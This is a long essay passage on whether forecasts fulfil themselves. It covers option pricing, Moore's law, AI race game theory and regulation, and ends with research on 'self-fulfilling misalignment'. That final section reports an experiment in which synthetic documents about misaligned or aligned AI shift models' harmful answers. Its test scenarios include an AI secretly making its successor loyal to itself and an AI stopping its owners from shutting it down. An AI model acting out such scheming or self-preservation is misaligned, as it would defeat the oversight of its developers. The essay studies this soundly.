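It is harder to show that the formula lowered prices, because Black and Scholes published it in the same year the exchange opened. Before then, brokers had sold options individually, often to members of the public who could not easily compare prices. The exchange introduced standard contracts and let professionals compete to trade them, which might have lowered prices even if nobody had used the formula. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that the two effects cannot be separated with any certainty. There is better evidence that the formula narrowed gaps in implied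 volatility.

### The crash of 1987

A put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, protects an investor against a fall in the market, but it is expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could use the mathematics to copy a put by trading shares, much as Black, Scholes and Merton had copied a call. He helped to set up a firm that sold this service as "portfolio insurance".

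The copy requires an investor to sell as prices fall. With the same figures as before, someone who wanted to protect 100 shares would hold 57 and keep the rest of the money in safe loans. If the price then dropped quickly from $100 to $90, the formula would require them to cut their holding to 19. One investor can sell 38 shares without noticeably affecting the price. If many large funds follow the formula at once, their sales lower the price further, which requires them to sell even more.

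On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, its worst day ever. The futures contracts (agreements to trade at a later date) that portfolio insurers used most fell by 29%. Rubinstein and Jens Jackwerth calculated that if prices had followed the model's random walk, the probability of that 29% fall would have been 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Leland recalled that his firm's futures trader warned his bosses that prices would go to zero if he made all the sales the method required.

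Implied volatilities have not been equal since the crash of October 1987. Options that pay out after a steep fall now tend to cost more than the original formula would allow, perhaps because traders take the risk of another crash into account. MacKenzie and Bamford call this counterperformativity, because people using the model helped to produce an event that undermined it. They add that nobody knows how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. Share prices also fell that month in countries that had hardly any portfolio insurance, so there must have been other causes.

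Their second case is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to judge the safety of complicated bundles of loans, and they gave the software to the banks that assembled the bundles. The banks then searched for the loans that paid the most interest while still earning a high rating. Since risky loans pay more, the banks were in effect looking for the riskiest loans that could still earn that rating. Standard & Poor's 2006 assumptions about defaults on bundles of risky mortgages were defensible on past evidence, but the actual default rates were about a hundred times higher.

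People can also use a model because they do not want it to come true. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between every buyer and seller of options on American exchanges, and its failure would halt organised options trading in the country. When MacKenzie visited Chicago in 1999 and 2000, he found that the corporation was using a family of models in which extreme price movements are common. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had promoted these models in the 1960s, but most financial economists had abandoned them. The corporation used them to help decide how much money traders' firms had to deposit against losses. Larger deposits make it less likely that one firm's losses will bring down others, which also makes extreme price movements less likely.

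This is close to what Jonas wanted from prophecies of doom, but it does not require Dupuy's pretence that the catastrophe is certain. The corporation only had to calculate deposits as if crashes were more common than standard models implied, without convincing anyone that one was coming. A government could treat replacement similarly, for example by requiring AI companies to prepare for losing control of a system, even if the government thought this unlikely.

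### Do models spread because they work?

The management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argued in 2005 that economic theories can become self-fulfilling by shaping institutions, social norms and language. An experiment by Varda Liberman and colleagues supports their claim about language. Pairs of people played a game in which each could cooperate or exploit the other. About two-thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game and about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game, although the rules and payments were identical.

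Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in 2009 that Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton had exaggerated the power of belief. Felin and Foss argued that people adopt theories because the theories work, and that reality and human nature limit what a shared belief can create. If a formula for option prices were badly wrong, traders who relied on it would lose money and give it up. Ferraro and his colleagues answered that theories can spread and change behaviour for reasons other than accuracy.

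MacKenzie himself agrees with some of the criticism. Healy quotes him rejecting the "crude claim" that any formula would have worked if "sufficiently authoritative people" had proposed it. For example, a formula that priced every option at a dollar would have ruined anyone who sold options at that price.

Gladstein's first day shows how both sides can be right. The formula described actual prices badly, but he adopted it because he thought he could make money by trading against those prices. He could not have kept doing so if the formula had been worthless, so it was a useful guide to trading before it described the market well.

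Other critics deny that the market ever fitted the model. Nicolas Brisset, in *On Performativity*, argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, citing the 1987 crash as evidence. A model that nearly rules out crashes may look accurate for fourteen years only because there has been no crash. Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb go further and claim that traders had good rules of thumb before 1973 and kept using them afterwards. These objections are stronger against the claim that the model reshaped the market to match it than against the narrower claim that traders who followed Black's instructions evened out implied volatilities.

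Economists have also designed whole markets. In the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission sold radio frequencies through auctions that game theorists had helped plan, and supporters of Callon's idea saw this as theory made real. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) argues that the auctions did not make auction theory, or any other theory, true.

Mäki, in *Saving Austin From MacKenzie*, argues that Callon and MacKenzie use "performativity" differently from Austin. Saying "I do" at a wedding is part of getting married, whereas publishing a formula is not part of a price. MacKenzie and Bamford accept this point and say they are studying causes and effects. No one can make humanity's replacement happen merely by announcing it, so if forecasts of replacement shape the future, they must also do so by causing people to act.

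### Moore's law

Technology forecasts can work much like financial models. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical computer chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, taking the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. People came to call the trend Moore's law, although nothing in physics requires it.

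American chip companies began publishing a joint roadmap in the early 1990s, and companies in Europe and Asia joined them at the end of the decade. The roadmap turned the trend into technical targets for each year, such as how fine the lines on a chip should be, and marked the ones nobody yet knew how to meet. A company that made lenses or chemicals could see what its customers would need several years later and start work before anyone placed an order.

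By 1996 Moore was calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", explaining that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to the curve. However, it hardly fits Biggs's definition, which requires the people involved to be confused about cause and effect. The engineers knew, and Moore told them, that the trend continued because they worked to continue it.

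It is difficult to say how much the roadmap added. Chips had followed Moore's trend for about three decades before the industry published a roadmap, so it cannot explain the early progress, though companies may have planned around the trend privately. Progress also depended on physical limits. In the mid-2000s, chips stopped getting much faster with each generation because they overheated, even though people expected and wanted more speed. The international roadmap ended in 2016, when shrinking components further had become extremely difficult and expensive.

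In 1998 the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise about technology can become an obligation. Researchers say something will be possible, and funders and colleagues accept the promise and put it on their agendas. The researchers then have to deliver it, while other people plan as if they will. In 2006 Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed this field, by then known as the sociology of expectations, and described expectations as a way to attract money, justify projects and coordinate people who might never meet. They also stressed how often hype leads to disappointment, so a promise that attracts investment does not always come true.

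### Could AI timelines work as roadmaps?

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' errors fall predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Such a scaling law is a conditional forecast. If a company trains a model with ten times the computing power, the model's error should fall by roughly a known amount, whatever anyone believes. A forecast of when that will happen also depends on how quickly companies buy computers.

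Suppose, with invented numbers, that some capability needs about a thousand times today's computing power. Companies would reach that in five years if they quadrupled their computing power each year, and in ten if they doubled it. Investors who expect the capability in five years may fund the faster growth, while those who expect it in ten may fund only the slower. Either forecast would then come true if investors believed it, like the two extreme forecasts on the S-shaped curve.

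An AI timeline works as a roadmap only if the people who pay for computers and research use it in their plans and spend differently because of it. The extra spending also has to produce the capability. If the obstacle is an idea that nobody has had, money may not buy it by the forecast date. Felin and Foss had this limit in mind.

There is some evidence that AI companies and investors use forecasts in this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, write that forecasting models based on computing power "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". OpenAI has also set itself a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target shows that a company plans around a date, but not that a forecast made it spend more. The company might have bought the same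 computers anyway because its products were selling well. Internal documents showing that managers enlarged or brought forward a project after reading a forecast would be better evidence.

If forecasts do raise investment, forecasters should be careful about treating investment as evidence that their forecasts are right. A fund manager may buy shares in a data-centre company because of a forecaster's published timeline, and the forecaster may then cite the share price as independent support for the timeline.

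A small group can be enough to make such a forecast come true. Biggs gives an example from the stock market. Economists found that shares in small companies earned higher returns than theory predicted, and a few investors bought them for that reason. Later studies found that the advantage had disappeared, and most investors did not need to know about the research for this to happen. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI systems, so a timeline might likewise affect progress without persuading the public.

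### Scenarios that leave out the reaction

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for describing a society that hardly responds to what is happening to it. He concentrates on two scenarios from 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulating until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a form of replacement in which AI systems take over economic, cultural and political roles from people, whose institutions slowly stop serving them.

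Both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, as when one failing institution weakens another. Jedlička's main objection is that they leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people noticing that they are losing influence and organising against it. He connects this omission to Merton's bank and MacKenzie's work. People respond to their interpretation of events, so the effect of AI on society will depend partly on what they think AI is doing. He suggests that if a company dismisses staff because of bad management and the public blames AI, the blame may matter more politically than the real cause.

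He coins the term "social singularity" for "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". He uses "technological singularity" to mean a threshold in AI development, such as runaway self-improvement. People who expect that threshold may act strongly enough to redirect the technology before anyone reaches it, so the forecast could defeat itself. He also says people may instead speed AI up, ignore the warnings, or form a bloc that defends AI because their jobs depend on it.

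His evidence that people will resist is mixed. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines two decades later. He acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. His recent examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 negotiations over AI. He accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. These cases make a wholly passive society implausible, but they do not show that resistance would be enough.

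A defender could treat the scenarios as conditional forecasts, like Report 9's figure for an epidemic that nobody responds to. Kulveit and colleagues also have a partial answer to Jedlička, since they expect that governments with AI could contain a revolt. On that view, people can react effectively only while those in power still need their work and cooperation.

### Capability and replacement

People can use a capability roadmap to plan their work. An engineer who reads that chips will need lines half as wide in four years knows what problem to work on, and a manager knows what to budget for. A forecast that AI will replace humanity can't be used this way. No company has assigned anyone to bring it about, and nobody could tell a supplier what parts are needed or check at the end of the year whether the work was on schedule.

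Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of replacement fulfil themselves. At most, it shows that engineers who share a timetable can help make it come true. A timetable for AI could speed up companies' development of systems capable of taking control. Whether those systems did take control would depend on other things, including how well their developers understood them and how much authority people gave them.

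A replacement forecast can still give people a motive. Biggs thinks that theories such as Marxism and free-market economics inspire action because they combine a claim about how the world works with an ideal. He summarises the Marxist version as "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!" Sutton's talks have a similar form, since they welcome an outcome he calls inevitable. But while a revolutionary could join a party or organise a strike, someone who leaves Sutton's talk eager to help would probably work on making AI more capable, which would require a different plan.

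## How forecasts of replacement could bring it about

In 2018 Stephane Kasriel, chief executive of the freelancing website Upwork, objected to extreme forecasts about AI, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's view that humans could become the pets of robots. In Axios' *Robots could be a self-fulfilling nightmare*, Kasriel called such talk "incredibly irresponsible in my view because it will become a self fulfilling prophecy". He argued that people convinced of that outcome have no reason to invest in preventing it, and in particular no reason to pay for training workers.

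Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made a similar charge in April 2026. Tang described a business owner who believes that "AI will replace 80 percent of the workforce" and so reorganises the company and dismisses most of the staff. Tang suggests that people should ask "Is it truly a prediction, or is it a command?" when they hear that a trend is irreversible.

Both were speaking mainly about jobs. Wozniak's remark about pets describes a kind of replacement, but the harms Kasriel then listed were unemployment, inequality and unrest. Tang's business owner can make the forecast come true within one company just by dismissing people, even if the AI does their work badly. Nobody could bring about humanity's replacement so easily, because AI systems would also have to be capable of running the world.

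To extend the charge from jobs to replacement, someone has to defend four premises:

1. People whose actions affect the outcome believe the forecast.
2. Their belief changes what they do.
3. What they do makes replacement more likely.
4. Without the forecast, they would have acted differently.

The argument needs the last premise because people can come to expect replacement without a forecaster's help. An engineer who has watched AI systems take over most of her work may expect it without having read Butler or Sutton.

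There are three main ways in which all four premises could be true. Governments or companies might race because they expect their rivals to. Investors and researchers might put their money and careers into the technology that forecasters say is coming. And people who could have prevented replacement might give up. (Forecasts also end up in the training data of AI systems, which could affect the outcome without changing anyone's mind.)

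### Two governments deciding whether to race

Suppose two governments must each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back until they know how to control it. The table gives invented payoffs for one government, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The other government's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | The other government restrains | The other government races |
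|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each government likes mutual restraint best, but the worst outcome is to hold back while the other races. Its choice therefore depends on q, the probability that the other will show restraint:

Expected payoff from restraint = 4q

Expected payoff from racing = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Restraint is better when 4q is greater than 2 + q, which means that q has to be more than two-thirds.

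If each government thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both hold back. Suppose a forecaster they both trust then announces that nobody will be able to resist building superintelligence, and each government's confidence that the other will hold back falls to 60%. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, as the forecaster predicted, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4. A trusted forecast of restraint could also fulfill itself, by raising each government's confidence from 60% to 70%.

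Game theorists call this an assurance game because each government will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will. Both governments are trackers in Palacio-Vera's sense, since each wants to do what the other does.

A government can react to a forecast without believing it. If its officials think the forecast is nonsense but suspect that a rival government believes it, they will expect the rival to race to develop AI and may decide to race too. A public forecast could therefore start a race even if neither government believed the forecast. A private briefing to one government would be less likely to do so, because the other would not know about it.

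The forecast also has to lower each government's confidence from above two-thirds to below it. If confidence falls from 95% to 75%, both governments still hold back. If it was already at 40%, they were going to race anyway.

If racing against a government that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the world permanently, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q. This is greater than 4q for every possible value of q, so each government does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had held back.

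A forecaster who predicts a race in the prisoner's dilemma will be right, but the forecast is not self-fulfilling, because both governments would race even if the forecaster kept quiet.

A treaty might turn the prisoner's dilemma back into the assurance game. If it imposed a penalty of 2 on a government that raced while the other held back, racing alone would be worth 3 again. Forecasts can therefore matter indirectly even in a prisoner's dilemma, if they persuade diplomats that a treaty is not worth attempting.

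Governments may also be wrong about the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. Suppose a government in the original game accepted this and lowered its payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to −1. Racing would then be worth 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1, which is always less than the 4q from restraint, so the government would hold back whatever it expected its rival to do.

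A government that expected AI to replace humanity would have little reason to race to build it, because it would not expect to control the AI it built. The forecast most likely to start a race is that superintelligence is coming and that whoever owns it will rule.

### What the talk of a race has done

American officials and executives often make that forecast about China. It assumes that people in one country will still be in charge, so it is not a forecast of replacement. But if it leads governments to build superintelligence carelessly, it could cause a replacement that nobody predicted.

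*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. It warned that governments and companies might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. Since then the rhetoric has reached the top of the American government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks.

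China does not seem to have been running the same race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and its government has not gathered the country's computing power into a national project. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They point out that the United States has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

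These accounts are not fully independent. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper. Published plans also would not reveal a secret programme. The heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than their American competitors.

If the accounts are right, the claim that China was racing to AGI was false when Americans began to make it, as Merton's definition requires. It would become self-fulfilling if China started to race in response, which Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to do. Transformer reports one piece of evidence that the rhetoric has already had an effect there. During a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a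 race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

That is a single remark, and it is more about American policy than about anyone's forecast. In Grunberg's terms, China would be reacting to the actions of people who believed the forecast. The rhetoric also has not prevented all cooperation. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

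How much a race would increase the chance of replacement is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI is faster and easier without worrying about safety. A race would leave less time to work out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would take money and researchers away from that work. Governments would keep more secrets and find it harder to cooperate on safety research. The least cautious competitor might also decide the outcome for everyone.

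Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in a widely read 2024 essay. He argued that the United States should compete fiercely, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he took for granted that Washington would want to do this and that China would not attack before the United States won. His plan also requires the US government to believe it has a lead, which it will not believe if it keeps hearing that China is about to overtake it.

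### Money and talent

Investors can speed up the development of powerful AI even if no government decides to race. The forecasts that attract their money are usually about how capable and valuable AI will become. A forecast of replacement is less likely to attract them, because someone who expects humans to lose control of the economy might doubt that investors will still receive dividends.

The same person may make both kinds of forecast. In 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes his estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Russell wanted senators to understand what was driving the companies, but an investor could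 have taken the same estimate as a reason to invest in them.

Aschenbrenner's essay is a clearer case. It called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy supply, and soon after publishing it he started a hedge fund. According to Transformer, the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, which it invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. His investors presumably found his forecast credible. If the fund buys existing shares from other investors, however, it supports the expansion only indirectly, by raising share prices and so making it easier for the companies to raise money.

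Some forecasts fail to raise money. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Money can also go to companies that do little to advance AI. Palladium's *The Threat of Automation Is a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Ryan Khurana, 2019) cites a survey by the investment firm MMC Ventures of 2,830 European start-ups that the firm had identified as focused on AI. The survey found that 40% of them used no machine learning, although AI companies attracted 15% more funding on average than other software companies. Khurana argued that businesses automate because they think every other business is about to, even when the machines do not work well. His main example is Tesla,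 where Elon Musk admitted that "humans are underrated" after heavy automation of the Model 3 factory hurt production.

AI has improved enormously since Khurana wrote, and investors paid for much of that improvement. But they may now be responding more to AI companies' large revenues than to any forecast.

There is less evidence about researchers. Some people, including some of OpenAI's founders, have gone into AI because they feared it, and others have gone into safety research for the same reason. A forecast that attracts both groups could make replacement more likely or less likely, depending on which group accomplishes more.

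### Giving up

Political scientists have a simple formula for when it makes sense to vote. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed in 1968 that a person should vote if

P × B + D > C

P is the voter's estimate of the probability that their vote will decide the election. B is the benefit if their side wins, D is the value they place on doing their duty, and C is the cost of voting.

The same formula can describe someone deciding whether to campaign for controls on AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing replacement is worth 1,000,000 to them, their sense of duty is worth 2, and campaigning costs 10. They should campaign if P, their chance of making the difference, is more than 8 in a million. A forecast that replacement is 90% likely might leave P above that threshold, because it does not rule out that a campaign would work. A claim that replacement is inevitable implies that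 P is zero, so people who believe it would campaign only if their sense of duty outweighed the cost, however much they cared about the outcome.

On this reasoning, inevitability claims should discourage people more than high probabilities do. The closest experiments concern elections, and they test probabilities rather than inevitability claims. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some people saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and others saw both. With the polls used in the study, a 55% share of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw only the 55% share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw only the 87% chance expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. About one in ten of those who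 saw only a chance of winning seem to have mistaken it for a share of the vote.

The researchers then tested behaviour with a game. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams for five rounds of voting. A vote cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, so a deciding vote was worth $4. Voting therefore made financial sense only for players with more than a one-in-four chance of casting the deciding vote. Before each vote, players saw a forecast that the researchers had generated at random.

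People voted less often when the forecast was more lopsided. Compared with even odds, a forecast that gave one team a 70% chance of winning lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% forecast lowered it by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). The forecast vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

The experiment shows that a confident forecast can reduce effort, but not that this makes the forecast come true. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between players whose team was ahead and those whose team was behind. If 60 people support one team and 40 support the other, and a tenth of each group stays at home, the larger team still wins 60% of the votes. A forecast of replacement might reduce effort more on one side. People who campaign against replacement do so largely because they hope to succeed, whereas engineers who build AI systems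 get their salaries whether or not they think the outcome is settled.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls from mainland France came out. Field experiments that tell people how close a race is have had less success in changing turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) asked voters how close they thought the 2010 races for state governor would be, before and after showing them different polls. Westwood and colleagues list this among the experiments that found no effect on turnout, and note that researchers who send such messages by postcard cannot tell whether anyone reads them. Telephone messages did have an effect on the people who answered.

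### Regulators and the public

Politicians have more influence over AI than most voters do, and some of them have described its development as unstoppable. Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Witnesses from the technology industry often suggested that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen".

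Leach concludes that this belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing or meaningfully shaping AI. Blumenthal instead pointed to profit and weak rules, comparing AI to a gold rush in which everyone was after the gold and there were hardly any law enforcers. That reasoning can also support stronger rules. Although Blumenthal had given up on a pause, he still sought regulation. In September 2023, less than two months after making the comparison, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most powerful AI models.

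Leach also points out that industry representatives contradicted themselves by telling senators that AI was inevitable but also so fragile that heavy regulation would hold it back. If regulation could do that, AI's course is not inevitable. Executives may believe one of these claims and use the other because it is persuasive. If so, their talk of inevitability is not reliable evidence of why they act as they do.

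The argument that the US must beat China in an AI race is more common than the argument that AI cannot be stopped. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it has limited regulation at home and reduced international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle. Transformer reports that in 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the industry also had other objections and many lobbyists, so the veto doesn't show that the forecast about China was decisive.

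AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that such stories make the current course of AI "appear inevitable". The institute campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it has an interest in saying this. But companies are not the only ones who make AI sound unstoppable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic language in the writing of both the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects technology and free markets to make people better off, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be disastrous. The latter says international cooperation could prevent the disaster. Its forecast is therefore a warning, though a reader who thinks such cooperation impossible may conclude that disaster is inevitable.

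The American public still wants AI regulated. Of 1,330 adults surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. Yet 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. The survey shows that pessimism about AI and demand for regulation can exist together. It does not rule out resignation, because people can support regulation without expecting it to work or doing anything to bring it about.

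*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers and found a 59.8% probability of strong concern about AI becoming uncontrollable among people who thought current regulation was not strict enough, compared with 28.7% among those who thought it was appropriate. If fear of uncontrollable AI made people give up, one might expect the opposite. But these are correlations, and a general distrust of technology could explain both answers. People who fear that AI will escape control also don't necessarily think this is inevitable, and may want strict rules now because of that fear.

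No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who come to believe that AI is unstoppable support regulation less. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to avoid stories of "inevitable harms", which is sensible if such stories discourage people, but the advice is not evidence that they do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If so, people may have stayed out of the politics of AI to avoid a political quarrel rather than because they think AI is unstoppable.

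### Would it happen anyway?

Companies can make money from AI, and governments fear falling behind one another. These motives might lead to replacement even if nobody had ever forecast it. Blumenthal's gold rush and Vinge's argument about bans both depend on them, and in the prisoner's dilemma they are enough to produce a race whatever forecasts the players have heard.

A strong technological determinist would go further and say that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. Jedlička objects that this view understates how institutions, interests and the meanings people attach to a technology help to direct it. He is probably right, but profit is one of those interests, so even if people direct AI's development, forecasts of replacement may have little influence on it.

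The pursuit of profit also involves forecasting. Investors put money into AI because they expect it to be worth a great deal, just as prospectors went to California because they expected to find gold. But these are forecasts of wealth, and AI would have been just as attractive to investors if Butler, Moravec and Sutton had never mentioned replacement.

A better reply is that forecasts do not have to be the main cause, because a small influence can decide an outcome that is close to a threshold. Ratifying a treaty takes the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 if everyone is present. Suppose a treaty would lower the chance of replacement from 90% to 10%, and talk of inevitability persuades two supporters that voting for it is pointless. If the treaty had 68 supporters before, it now fails. With 80 it would still pass, and with 50 it would have failed anyway.

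Nobody knows in advance how close a vote will be. If the number of supporters were equally likely to be anything from 40 to 79, losing two would defeat the treaty in two cases out of 40, or 5% of the time. The talk of inevitability would then raise the chance of replacement by an average of 4 percentage points (5% of 80). That is a serious increase in the risk of losing control of the future, but far too small to justify saying that the forecast caused replacement if it happened. The estimate also depends on the forecast taking two votes from the treaty and adding none, but an alarmed senator might vote for a treaty that they would otherwise have ignored.

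The weakest of the four premises is that people would have acted differently without the forecast. Experimental evidence indicates that confident forecasts can change behaviour, at least in a game about elections, and racing and weak regulation would plausibly make replacement more likely. But nobody has shown that a forecast of replacement led a government or an AI company to choose a more dangerous course than it would have chosen anyway because of money, rivalry and its own view of the technology.

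The argument also assumes that the people who matter believe the forecast, which is doubtful. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. An official who thinks this may still oppose regulation, but not because he has resigned himself to humanity's replacement.

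## Forecasts that AI systems learn from

A forecast of replacement might affect AI systems directly, even if no official or executive believes it. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes predictions that AI will take over and stories in which it does. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training a model to predict an essay about powerful AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. He called this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner described the effect as still "pretty hypothetical".

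### From text to behaviour

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. To predict how a story about a robot continues, it has to learn how robots in stories usually behave. The resulting model, called a base model, can continue almost any text but has no settled character. If the text begins "You are an AI assistant", the base model continues it as an AI assistant would, based on what it learned in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mixture of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when it plays such a part.

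In post-training, developers give the base model examples of good conversations and reward it for good answers, which makes its character more consistent. But the examples cannot cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. For example, users rarely tell a chatbot that its owners plan to destroy it and then give it the means to stop them, but novelists and screenwriters often put an AI in that position.

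A forecast could therefore contribute to replacement if it influences what a model learns about how AIs behave, if enough of that influence remains after post-training, and if the model behaves accordingly.

### Training models on different text

Tice and colleagues tested the first two steps by training models that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

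The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with nearly everything about AI removed. For other models, they added artificial documents in which AI systems faced a dangerous choice and took either the harmful option or the good one. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. When added throughout training, they made up about 1% of the text. In a different version, they appeared only in a final stage of a billion tokens and made up half of its text.

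The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a harmful and a good option. In one question, based on a passage in the AI 2027 scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents had not described.

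| Text about AI | Harmful answers, base model (%) | Base model, held-back questions (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Nearly all removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |

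Random guessing would choose the harmful option half the time, so the ordinary model's 44.7% is not much better than chance. That model was also the most inclined of all the models to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The rise to 50.8% is weak evidence of a preference for harm, particularly as the added documents made almost no difference on the held-back questions. The models that learned about misaligned AI at the end of training did clearly prefer the harmful option, but half of the text in their last stage of training described misbehaving AI, which no forecaster could arrange.

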